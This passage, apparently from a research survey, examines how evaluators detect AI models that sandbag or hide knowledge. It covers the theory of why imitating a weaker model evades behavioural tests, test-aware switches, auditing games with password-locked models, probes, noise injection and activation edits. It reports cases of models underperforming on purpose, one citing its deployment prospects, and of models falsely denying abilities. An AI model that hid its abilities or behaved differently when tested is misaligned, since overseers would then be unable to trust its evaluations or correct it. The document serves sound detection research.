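A tester would first have to find out which of the 100 questions about 2016 to 2019 were hard for someone in 2015. Forecasts that people made at the time would be a better guide than the scores of current models, which remember nearly all of the outcomes. If a model picked its 38 deliberate mistakes at random, it would be as likely to miss unsurprising events as surprising ones, and the tester could see that something was wrong. A model that imitated a commentator from 2015 would mostly miss the surprising events, as an honest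 forecaster would.

### How finely an evaluator can distinguish

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behaviour can be enough in general, however many new patterns testers look for. The argument begins with inputs that look the same to an agent, which the agent has to treat in the same way. Grouping these inputs together divides the whole set of inputs into a partition. An evaluator is also an agent, and its partition determines its resolution, meaning how fine a difference it can detect.

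An examinee B is at least as sharp as an evaluator A if B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can. In symbols, with s ~ s′ meaning that an agent cannot tell s and s′ apart:

s ~ s′ for B implies s ~ s′ for A

A small version of Mahran's example has four inputs. Each is a worked solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The judge reads only the final answer, so a valid and a flawed solution look the same to it if they have the same answer. The examinee receives a solution, has to send one back, and passes if the judge can't tell the two apart. Mahran calls this an echo test.

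The table shows the replies of four examinees, with V for valid and F for flawed.

| Examinee | Reply to V3 | Reply to F3 | Reply to V8 | Reply to F8 | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything but hides that it reads the reasoning | V3 | V3 | V8 | V8 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the final answer | V3 | V3 | V8 | V8 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the final answer and takes an 8 for a 3 | V3 | V3 | V3 | V3 | Fails both 8s |
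| Reads the reasoning but takes an 8 for a 3 | V3 | F3 | V3 | F3 | Fails both 8s |

An examinee that reads everything can act as if it read only the final answer. Mahran calls this emulation from above. An examinee at least as discerning as its evaluator can ignore any distinction the evaluator doesn't make, so it can behave like an agent that sees no more than the evaluator does.

An examinee that takes an 8 for a 3 cannot hide its weakness in the same way. It must treat V3 and V8 alike, and no single reply is right for both. This is detection from below, and it works only if the judge sends both solutions. The examinee could still pass by luck if it answers at random. Its best chance is to give each number half the time, which gets both solutions right with probability 1/4. Its chance of passing five rounds in a row is then (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

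If the judge treated every failure as a sign of concealment, it would flag the two examinees that misread an 8 and miss the one that was hiding something. Mahran therefore recommends also trying any concealment test on models that are weak but not concealing anything, because a test that flags many concealing models may only be detecting poor performance.

Suppose a better judge also reads the reasoning. The examinee that reads everything can then prove it by sending each solution back unchanged. If it keeps replying V3 and V8, it fails on both flawed solutions, as does the examinee that can't read the reasoning. The better judge lets a willing examinee demonstrate its ability, but it cannot tell an unwilling examinee from an incapable one.

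If a model is at least as sharp as a weaker one, some rule for choosing its replies would reproduce the weaker model's reply to every input. If the model followed that rule, a tester who sees only the replies would get the same data from both models, no matter which questions were asked or how good the judge was.

Mahran's result concerns the mechanism itself, which provides a step missing from the proof about economic forecasts. That proof varied only the answer of a model that nobody could observe. If a model can reproduce all the answers of a model that lacks the information, anyone who sees only those answers cannot tell concealment from real ignorance.

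### What a perfect imitation requires

Mahran proves that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists, but not that a model could find or follow it. To imitate a weaker model, a real model would need to have information about how the weaker one behaves, compute the weaker one's replies and avoid mistakes.

A model has to know how it will be judged if its copy is approximate rather than exact, because an approximate copy must be accurate wherever the evaluator could notice a difference. In the example, suppose the examinee that reads everything believes, wrongly, that the judge looks only at the reasoning. It might reply V3 to both valid solutions and F3 to both flawed ones. It would then get the 8s wrong, and the judge would mistake it for another kind of weak examinee, one that really does take an 8 for a 3, because their replies would match.

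Mahran makes the general point that for any set of replies, one can describe an honest agent that would have given them. A tester can recognize concealment only by assuming something about how honest agents behave, such as which mistakes a weak model usually makes. Clinicians make the same sort of assumption when they suspect feigning at a score of 45 out of 50.

Working out the weaker model's replies can also be hard. Claude Opus 5 was poor at aiming for an intermediate score, and two small Llama models settled on option I when they had to identify an answer and avoid it. But Claude Opus 5 was good at reproducing a student's mistakes when the prompt described the misconception behind them. Cacioli also notes that, in an adversarial auditing game, models trained to imitate weaker ones defeated detection methods based on accuracy.

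When a model imitates a weaker one, mistakes in the imitation can reveal it. If the model departs from the weaker model's answers on 1 percent of questions, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without a departure, and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500. But the tester can only recognize a departure by knowing what the weaker model would have said.

A larger test can also expose an imitator whose overall score is slightly off, though not one that copies weak models exactly. Suppose honest weak models get 25 percent of the questions right and an imitator gets 20 percent. With 100 questions, the standard error of the imitator's score is 4 percentage points, so the tester can't tell much from a gap of 5. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the gap is clear.

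The theory is less useful for detecting real weakness in language models. Mahran counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word can distinguish any two prompts. Such a model normally gives a wrong answer because it lacks the skill to find the right one, and the partition contains no information about skill. Detection from below rarely applies to such a model, but emulation from above nearly always does, at least in principle.

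### Claims that a model cannot do something

The results are lopsided because failure is much easier to fake than success. Mahran concludes that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) has to assume that the model is cooperating if it relies on behaviour alone to show that the model lacks an ability.

Mahran calls an examinee cooperative if it passes whenever the distinctions it can draw would allow it to, so it must also understand how the evaluator judges replies. A willing model that misunderstood the task would not count as cooperative, and its failure would be weak evidence of what it could do. Mahran's definition adds this requirement to Harding and Sharadin's account, in which evaluators judge a capability on the outputs where the model was trying.

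A model's own statements cannot settle which explanation is correct. The judge can check a model's claim that it can tell V3 from V8 by sending it both. But if the model claims it can't, it can give the same reply to both, and no further question will prove the claim wrong.

It is often reasonable to assume that a system is cooperating with a test by answering as well as it can. That assumption is much less credible for a model such as Kimi K2.6, which often underperformed when researchers presented ordinary questions as a test for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who reports that such a model lacks an ability needs some evidence from outside the test that the model cooperated.

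### Models that behave differently outside the test

A model doesn't have to imitate a weaker one everywhere if it can recognize when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves an impossibility result for this case. The subject is alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour in general follows the goals and rules its developers intended, but the argument works equally well for hidden knowledge. It makes three assumptions:

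- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The model may respond to clues that a test is under way.
- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Since the two models behave identically throughout the test, any given set of results is equally likely from either. The evaluator therefore cannot use the results to determine which model was tested.

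The proof is correct, but its last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. As with the proof about economic forecasts, an evaluator could reject that assumption if ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce one of the two models. Santos-Grueiro therefore describes the theorem as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility.

Unlike Mahran's, the result also allows for a model that behaves exactly like a weaker one in every situation, so people could never discover the difference by using it. When two models differ outside the test, people can discover the difference once they start using them, although for a dangerous ability that may be too late.

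Evaluators can limit the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any given kind of reply in a test and its probability in ordinary use. Let I measure how much information the model's input gives about which of these situations it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that, if both situations are equally common:

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the input lets the model guess whether it is being tested with 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Then I is about 0.02 nats, and V is at most about 0.2. A model that refuses dangerous requests 90 percent of the time in tests would then refuse them at least 70 percent of the time in ordinary use. If the input lets the model guess correctly every time, the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. The input includes the questions themselves, so the model can recognize a test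 made up of unusual questions even if nobody labels it.

In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro programmed agents to cross a bridge over lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in ordinary use did. An agent programmed to take a short cut when the guardrails were missing failed in 0.008 percent of 100,000 test runs, compared with 0.009 percent for an agent that was always careful. In ordinary use, the short-cut agent failed in 48.4 percent of runs and the careful agent in 0.024 percent. Even 100,000 test runs did not reveal this difference, because all of them had guardrails.

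Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when the system message announced an evaluation and another when it announced ordinary use. With the system messages used in training, the model always gave the right label. In 2,880 cases with reworded messages, it gave the right label only 15.9 percent of the time and no valid label about two thirds of the time. Developers can therefore build such a switch into a model, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. This switch was also so fragile that an evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

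Evaluators can also ask for more than the text of the answers. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result about made-up facts. If a supervisor sees only text and lacks the resources to check it, an answer based on knowledge can look exactly like a plausible invention. They then measured models' uncertainty using the probabilities the models assigned to each successive token. This measure ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 76 percent of the time, while the best combination of clues from the text alone stayed below 70 percent. The improvement is useful but modest, and Mason and Anand expect it only under standard training, since a developer could in principle train a model to control those probabilities.

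### Assuming what the agent wants

Another approach is to assume more about the agent. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test for sandbagging that uses only a sequence of scores. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards.

In their version, an agent faces 50 safety tests and chooses one of five actions in each. Every action leads to a score between 0 and 90, with higher scores for more dangerous behaviour. The agent aims for high scores, but if its running total reaches a set limit, the evaluators shut it down. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can then act freely for some time.

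The best plan for such an agent usually involves sandbagging. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average, and the safest scores 2.4. With a limit of 1,000, the agent takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then switches mostly to less dangerous ones. With a limit of 200, it has to switch sooner and take the safest action more often.

Dyer and colleagues compare this plan with honest incompetence, which they represent as an agent that always takes the safest action. The test uses the ratio of two probabilities:

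probability of the scores if the agent is incompetent / probability of the scores if it follows the best plan

Suppose the scores in the first three tests are 90, 90 and 70. The most dangerous action produces a 90 with probability 0.75 and a 70 with probability 0.10, so taking it three times produces these scores with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.056. The safest action produces each score with probability 0.01, so taking it three times produces them with probability 0.000001. If the best plan starts with three dangerous actions, these scores are about 56,000 times more likely under that plan than under incompetence.

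In simulations with a limit of 500, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an enormous period of freedom afterwards. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless when the agent had enough to gain from surviving. The agent's best plan was then to take the safest action nearly all the time, which made its scores almost the same as an incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators conceal how strict the limit is and how much freedom the agent will have later.

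This is consistent with Mahran's result, since a sandbagging agent could always have made itself impossible to detect by taking the safest action. The test works because Dyer and colleagues assume that the agent also values high scores during the evaluation, so it would have to accept lower scores than it wants in order to imitate an incompetent agent perfectly. They also assume that they know exactly how much the agent values high scores and what an incompetent agent would do.

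An evaluator of a real language model knows none of this. The model might care only about what happens after the test, or it might have no such goal and be playing a role that the prompt suggested. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent aware of the statistical test could change its plan to avoid detection.

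## Looking inside a model and disturbing it

An evaluator with access to a model's parameters can record its activations while it answers questions, add random noise to the parameters, or train the model briefly on correct answers and see how far its score rises. These methods might distinguish a model from a weaker one even when their outputs match exactly.

The table shows what each explanation of a low score predicts if the methods work as intended.

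| Explanation | Looking for the right answer in the activations | Adding noise to the parameters | Training on a few correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The answer is absent | The score stays low | The score rises only by what the training teaches |
| Gating | The answer may be present | The score may rise | The score rises a lot |
| Suppression | The answer is present | The score may rise | The score rises a lot |
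| Role-play | The answer may be present | The score may rise | The score rises a lot |

All three methods can show that a model still has an answer, but they are much worse at showing what the model did with it. Knowing that the model still has the answer is often enough for a safety evaluator, but a forecaster has to tell gating from suppression, which is hard because the predictions for the two are nearly the same.

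### Reading an answer from the activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates something about a model's state from its activations. Write h for the list of activations at one layer, w for a list of weights and b for a constant. The probe's score is:

s = w · h + b

A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights from labelled examples, so that the score is high for one label and low for the other. The label might be whether the right answer to a question is "yes", or whether the model is being honest.

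Suppose a tester trains a probe on a model's activations for 1,000 yes/no questions about past events, asked without a date instruction. The tester then asks the model 100 questions about 2016 to 2019 and tells it to use only what was known in 2015. The model gets 60 right, but the probe gets 95 right from the model's activations. No forecaster in 2015 could have done so well, and the probe had not been trained on these questions, so the outcomes must have been present in the activations.

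That result would refute a developer's claim to have removed the knowledge. It would help the forecaster very little, because an answer can be present in the activations without affecting the output. The probe could get 95 right whether the model had gated the outcomes or suppressed them.

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. The answer may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, or it may appear only after the model has written several steps of reasoning. Probes for deception have similar weaknesses. Their results vary between models and generalize poorly from one type of deception to another, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

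### Five models and two teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in a game between two teams of three or four people. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to find those two without knowing the password or how the red team had made any of the models.

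The three honest models were included to test whether the blue team was too suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team also had the original Llama model for comparison, and knew it was honest.

For each model, the blue team stated how confident it was that the model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if its confidence was at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model or at most 50 percent for an honest one.

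| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and got one of the five models right. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it got two right. Calling all five honest would have got three right. The team's stated confidence figures probably exaggerate its real confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme numbers.

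Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The blue team was 92 percent confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, but only 75 percent confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, where it was.

The blue team had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model, and prompting raised its scores less than it raised Yew's. Some honest models improved after prompts that should not have helped any model, such as Bible verses. The team reported that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

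### Where the probes were right and wrong

The blue team trained its probes by telling each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, adding a true or false statement, and recording the activations. A probe trained this way may respond to pretending as well as to deceit. It would be poor at distinguishing suppression from role-play even if it detected both perfectly.

The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and did so more consistently than for any other model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores were lower when they supplied Cedar's password, and lower in the model the red team had made Cedar from. The difference remained after they took account of which questions Cedar had got right, so wrong answers alone did not explain it. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than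 when it blundered.

The probes also raised false alarms. Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating the options in multiple-choice questions both produced high scores. The red team had given Baobab these habits because it expected them to confuse the probes. The blue team could tell which words were responsible, but it had no way to subtract their effect and see whether anything suspicious was left.

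Maple seemed deceptive for a different reason. To put the models on a common scale, the blue team compared each model's probe scores on the test with its scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. Maple's probe scores on the test were high by that standard, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of conversations. An evaluator needs ordinary conversations that resemble the test as closely as possible, but the closer the resemblance, the harder it is to be sure the model is being honest in them.

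The probes failed on Oak, where their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team noticed because it had told each model to sandbag and checked whether the deception scores rose as accuracy fell. Oak's did not, so the team disregarded that probe. Without this check, the team might have taken low scores as evidence that Oak was honest.

After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of a model they had told to sandbag. These probes responded to Cedar on the hacking tasks and tic-tac-toe, but not on the reasoning tasks, where it was also sandbagging, and they still missed Oak. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features in the two sandbagging models, and found some related to hedging, refusal and programming errors. But in the original model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature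 during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing.

The method was therefore right about Cedar, but the blue team did not trust it. Their distrust was not unreasonable, since the method was wrong about Baobab and Maple.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task from a test. It repeated the training on that transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with the password, and the gains were largest where it had been sandbagging most.

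The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task or train Yew at all. When the researchers did this training afterwards, Oak's score on the hacking tasks rose by 35 percentage points. They think the blue team would probably have reached the right verdict on both models with this evidence, bringing its total to four correct verdicts out of five.

However, Oak's password raises its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, so the demonstration added 22 points beyond what the password unlocks. The demonstration may have taught Oak something, such as how to use the tools properly, or brought out an ability that the password doesn't. An evaluator who attributed the full 35 points to sandbagging would have estimated almost three times as much of it as the researchers could verify.

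Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Keeping the best of several versions favors lucky results, which may account for part of these gains. In tic-tac-toe, nearly every model rose to almost 100 percent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. As when researchers retrain a model on forgotten facts, it is hard to separate what the model was taught from what it already knew.

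The blue team tried to get around this problem by training on one test and measuring the gain on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking tasks and 41 points in tic-tac-toe. A science question cannot teach winning moves, so these gains look like good evidence of sandbagging, though an honest model can also improve this way. A programming demonstration raised the honest comparison model's score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training on those tasks directly. Oak gained almost nothing on the hacking tasks from training on other tests, so a model that underperforms on only one kind of task could pass this check.

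Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. The models soon stopped refusing, but their test scores mostly fell.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train a model on correct demonstrations from the same kind of test before measuring its ability. An evaluator who only wants to know that ability doesn't have to decide why the earlier score was low. A forecaster can't use this remedy, because training a model to give the right answers about 2016 to 2019 would undo the restriction the forecaster wants.

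### Adding noise

Random changes to a model's parameters should make it worse if it is already performing at its full ability. If it is performing below its ability, the changes may damage whatever lowers its score before they damage the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*.

They added random numbers to a model's parameters, starting with very small ones and increasing their size in 100 steps, and measured accuracy at each step. They did this with five different sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio:

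improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models answering normally and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were underperforming, most of which had been prompted to do so. A simple classifier given only the ratio was correct about 96 percent of the time, including on models left out of its training.

A ratio can be high even if noise restored no ability. Suppose a model told to fail gets 10 percent of four-option questions right. If noise disrupts it so much that it answers at random, it will get about 25 percent right, for a ratio of 2.5. The ratio of 10.29 must have started from an accuracy below 10 percent, so some of that rise could come from guessing. The results on grade-school maths problems are more convincing, because a model has to produce a number and is unlikely to get many right by chance. On those problems,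 the ratio was about 1.8 for two models told to underperform and 5.0 for one trained to do so.

Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but one of the files it read contained a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got 66.6 percent of 30 problems right, while two versions of the model with added noise got all 30 right. When the note instead said the model would not be deployed if it did badly, noise improved its best score by only 7.5 percent.

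Mistral Large wrote in one of its wrong answers that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment. The two noised versions that got everything right did not mention the note. Their correct answers show that the model had the ability. Noise may have disrupted a plan to fail, or it may have made the model less sensitive to the note, which would also have stopped it from role-playing a threatened machine.

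Later results were much weaker. Models that had only been instructed to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2, but when Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak after the game, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied widely (standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076). If the ratios were normally distributed, an evaluator who flagged every ratio above 1.1 would catch about half of the cases of sandbagging and wrongly flag about a fifth of the others.

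The contrast may arise partly because an instruction to fail is easier to disrupt than a habit trained into the parameters. But this can't be the whole explanation, because noise also worked on the two models that Tice and colleagues tested after such training. They point out that noise works only if it damages the sandbagging more than the skill, and that it may therefore work less well on difficult tasks, which need more fragile skills.

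Gan and colleagues further checked the premise by adding noise to Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model that got 90 percent of multiple-choice questions right. Its accuracy moved by less than a point and then collapsed. But a model that scores 90 percent has little room to improve. Honest models with middling scores matter most for false alarms, because noise or a better prompt might raise their scores for harmless reasons.

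A targeted change can recover more accuracy than noise can. Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to score lower, and found that it did so largely by favoring option D. They estimated how much the training had raised the model's score for D relative to the other letters, subtracted that amount, and tested the model on new questions. Accuracy rose from 52.6 to 73.2 percent. Because the correction was the same for every question, it could not have supplied the answers, so much of the lost accuracy had come from a preference for one letter rather than from lost knowledge.

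### Changing what a probe reads

A probe can show that some information is present in the activations, but researchers have to change that information to find out whether it affects the answer. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give some unwanted behaviour to study it, as the red team did with Cedar and Oak.

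They recorded the activations for 40 questions, once while a model was answering honestly and once while it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. They then let the model sandbag on new questions but changed its activations h along that direction:

h becomes h + (t − h · v)v

Here t is the average value along v during honest answers. If t is 4 and the sandbagging model has a value of 1, the edit raises it to 4 and leaves the rest of that layer unchanged. The researchers measured success as the share of lost accuracy the edit restored. If a model gets 90 percent right when honest and 20 percent when sandbagging, an edit that brings it to 87 percent recovers 67 of the 70 lost points, or 96 percent.

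An edit at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. As with the correction for option D, the edit used the same value of t for every question, so it could not have indicated which answer was right. This makes the result more persuasive than the restoration test on image classifiers, which inserted values from a network that could recognize the picture being tested.

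The edit worked only at certain layers. If the researchers made it too early, later layers restored the signal to sandbag, and if they made it too late, earlier layers had already determined the answer. A probe might still read the signal at a layer where the model no longer uses it and changing it would have no effect.

The method failed at every layer for models whose training had spread the change across many layers. For these models, Tan and colleagues restored full accuracy by inserting the activations that the password would have produced. An evaluator who suspects a model usually has no password. They may also lack the examples of honest answers needed to find the direction, and if they could reliably get such answers, they would have little need for the edit.

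A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Tan and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which changing a direction altered a model's output even though the unedited model did not use that direction. Their evidence is stronger than a single successful edit because they also predicted at which layers the edit should work. But it shows where a signal acts, not whether the model had computed the right answer before giving the wrong one.

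### When training sets an upper limit

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a test might succeed with other tools or a different approach. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on drawing out hidden abilities, notes that people have sometimes discovered what a model could do long after its release.

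A safety evaluator needs an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what would have to be true for training to provide one:

- If the model would underperform on the test, it would also underperform on the examples used for training.
- The training signal penalizes underperformance.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalizes.

The first condition fails if a model underperforms on very few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on colluding with other models, there is an even chance that this task is among the five used for testing. The evaluator might then mistake the poor result for a real limit on the model's ability. Oak's failures were selective in this way, so training on other tests did not expose them.

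A model might also recognize that it did not write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them well during training but still underperform when writing its own text. Redwood Research suggests mixing human-written and model-written passages at irregular intervals, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

The second condition depends on the quality of the demonstrations. If a model could do better than the person who wrote them, training it to imitate that person might lower its performance. This can happen before models are better than people at everything, because models often work differently. For example, in one benchmark of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. For tasks that people can't reliably judge, there may be no good training signal. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting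 truthful answers on such tasks under three realistic difficulties, and none did well under all three.

Evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without showing the model how to get them. But if the model never tries a successful strategy, there is nothing to reward. Redwood Research thinks people could often deal with this by telling the model to try a particular strategy and checking that it does.

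The auditing game supports the third condition best. Redwood Research argues that a few examples should be enough to remove sandbagging, just as a few are enough to stop a model refusing requests, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. A single demonstration was enough to remove it in Cedar and Oak. Learning the skills themselves would take far more than one example, so only large gains from so little training point to hidden ability.

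Redwood Research also considered whether evaluators could rule out sandbagging, and judged that the models of the time probably could not sandbag selectively. That argument is weaker now, because Kimi K2.6 underperformed only when the prompt presented the questions as a test for dangerous abilities.

### Models that nobody trained to fail

Cedar, Oak and the models that Tan and colleagues edited underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to, and they had no known motive for doing so. A model with goals of its own might resist training, adapt when an evaluator changed the test, or have the behaviour more deeply embedded in its parameters. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that a single demonstration may not work as well on such a model.

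For other methods, the bias could go the other way, because a model that reasons about whether to fail may represent what it is doing more clearly internally, which could make it easier for a probe to detect. The researchers offer some support for this from a practice game, in which the blue team found it easier to catch a model that had learned from examples of following an instruction to underperform. It is therefore hard to predict from a detector's good or bad result on a model organism how well it would work on a model that nobody designed to sandbag.

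Models sometimes deny abilities without any such design. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) describes asking Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things using text characters. It answered that it could draw a cat, a mango or a person skiing, but was unable to draw a bomb, tear gas or a person bullying another. In about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, the answer changed from "can" for the pleasant subject to "can't" for the unpleasant one, and it never changed in the opposite direction.

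No probe or retraining was needed here, because the cat shows that the model could make drawings out of text. Its denial that it could draw was false, and looks like a refusal that gave the wrong reason. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often this happens or why. Claude may have learned from human writing that people say "can't" when they mean "won't", or it may have been unsure because the question asked whether it was "physically" able to draw.

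These denials also differ from a strategic plan to fool an evaluator. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted but had not yet found evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

If a model has to work out when and how to fail, its written reasoning may reveal the plan, as Mistral Large's did. Such reasoning is better evidence when it changes with the incentive, because a model playing a part could also write about self-preservation. Finding no plan in the reasoning shows much less, since Cedar underperformed without writing anything incriminating. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties on which monitors depend are weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide.

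Developers have begun to report evidence from inside their models as well as what the models write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts of behavioural tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

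This measures awareness of being tested, not sandbagging. A model that recognizes a test might try harder, behave more cautiously or hold back an ability. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

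## Comparison with models that never had the answer

Suppose the tester with 100 questions about 2016 to 2019 also had a model whose training text stopped at the end of 2015. The tester could ask it the questions without any instruction about dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues define the forecaster's target as this model's answers, so the tester could observe them directly instead of inferring them from another model's behaviour.

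The tester could also use these answers to check whether a date instruction works, but matching totals would not be enough. If the instructed model and the never-informed model each get 60 of the 100 yes/no questions right, they may still disagree on as many as 80. The tester has to compare the answers question by question and allow for disagreement caused by random choices in training. If two never-informed models disagree with each other on 10 questions and the instructed model disagrees with each of them on 35, the instruction has not reproduced their ignorance. If the instructed model disagrees with each of them on only 10, the forecaster can use its answers, though a very accurate role-play would pass this check as easily as restriction would.

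A perfect comparison model would have the same design, size and fine-tuning as the model under test and differ only in the withheld information. Building one for a leading commercial model would mean repeating all of its training for every cutoff date of interest. Researchers have instead trained families of small models, with one version for each cutoff.

### Families of dated models

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of chat models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The underlying models were trained on about 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of dated web snapshots, archived news and scientific literature. Chat training examples are harder to match to an early cutoff because people and language models wrote most of the available ones recently. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to screen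 public collections for anything that appeared, or became important, after 1999. They kept about 425,000 examples that it passed with the highest possible confidence.

*DatedGPT* takes a stricter approach to chat training. A current model turns documents from each year's text into questions and answers, and a script checks that these contain only material from the document and connecting words from a fixed list. The twelve DatedGPT models have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and each took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train from scratch.

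In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on FineWeb, a collection of web text from 2013 to June 2025. They trained on the text in chronological order and removed references to later events from the chat examples.

| Family | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Score on MMLU, latest chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
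| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Under 2 billion | 70 billion | 24.8% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per version | 23.7% |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 23.1% |

The last column comes from *DatedGPT*. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and all three families score close to that. Five ordinary models of roughly similar size scored between 23 and 27 percent, so the dated text does not explain the low scores. On tests of common sense and language, Kelly and colleagues report that their models come close to well-known open models of comparable size but still trail them on several tasks.

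### Whether later text got in

A dated model can learn facts from after its cutoff if its documents are misdated. Errors can enter when printed material is digitized, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A page published in 2015 and edited in 2017 could also contain later facts but still be dated 2015.

*DatedGPT* avoids the second problem by using the date a program collected each web page. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain the result of the 2016 referendum. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes the dates in FineWeb as publication dates, while *DatedGPT* describes those in FineWeb-Edu, a related collection, as collection dates. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the exact cutoff.

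The chat examples could also introduce some hindsight that no word filter would catch. A current model selected the documents to turn into questions for DatedGPT, and its selection may reflect later events. This risk seems much smaller than that of leaving later news in the training text.

He and colleagues tested each ChronoGPT-Instruct version for leaks by giving it a list of three successive US presidents and asking for the next name. No version gave the right name for an election after its cutoff, but the versions also missed 16 of 83 names from before their cutoffs. The 2015 version, for instance, failed to name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008. Failure to name a president is therefore weak evidence that a model never read about the election.

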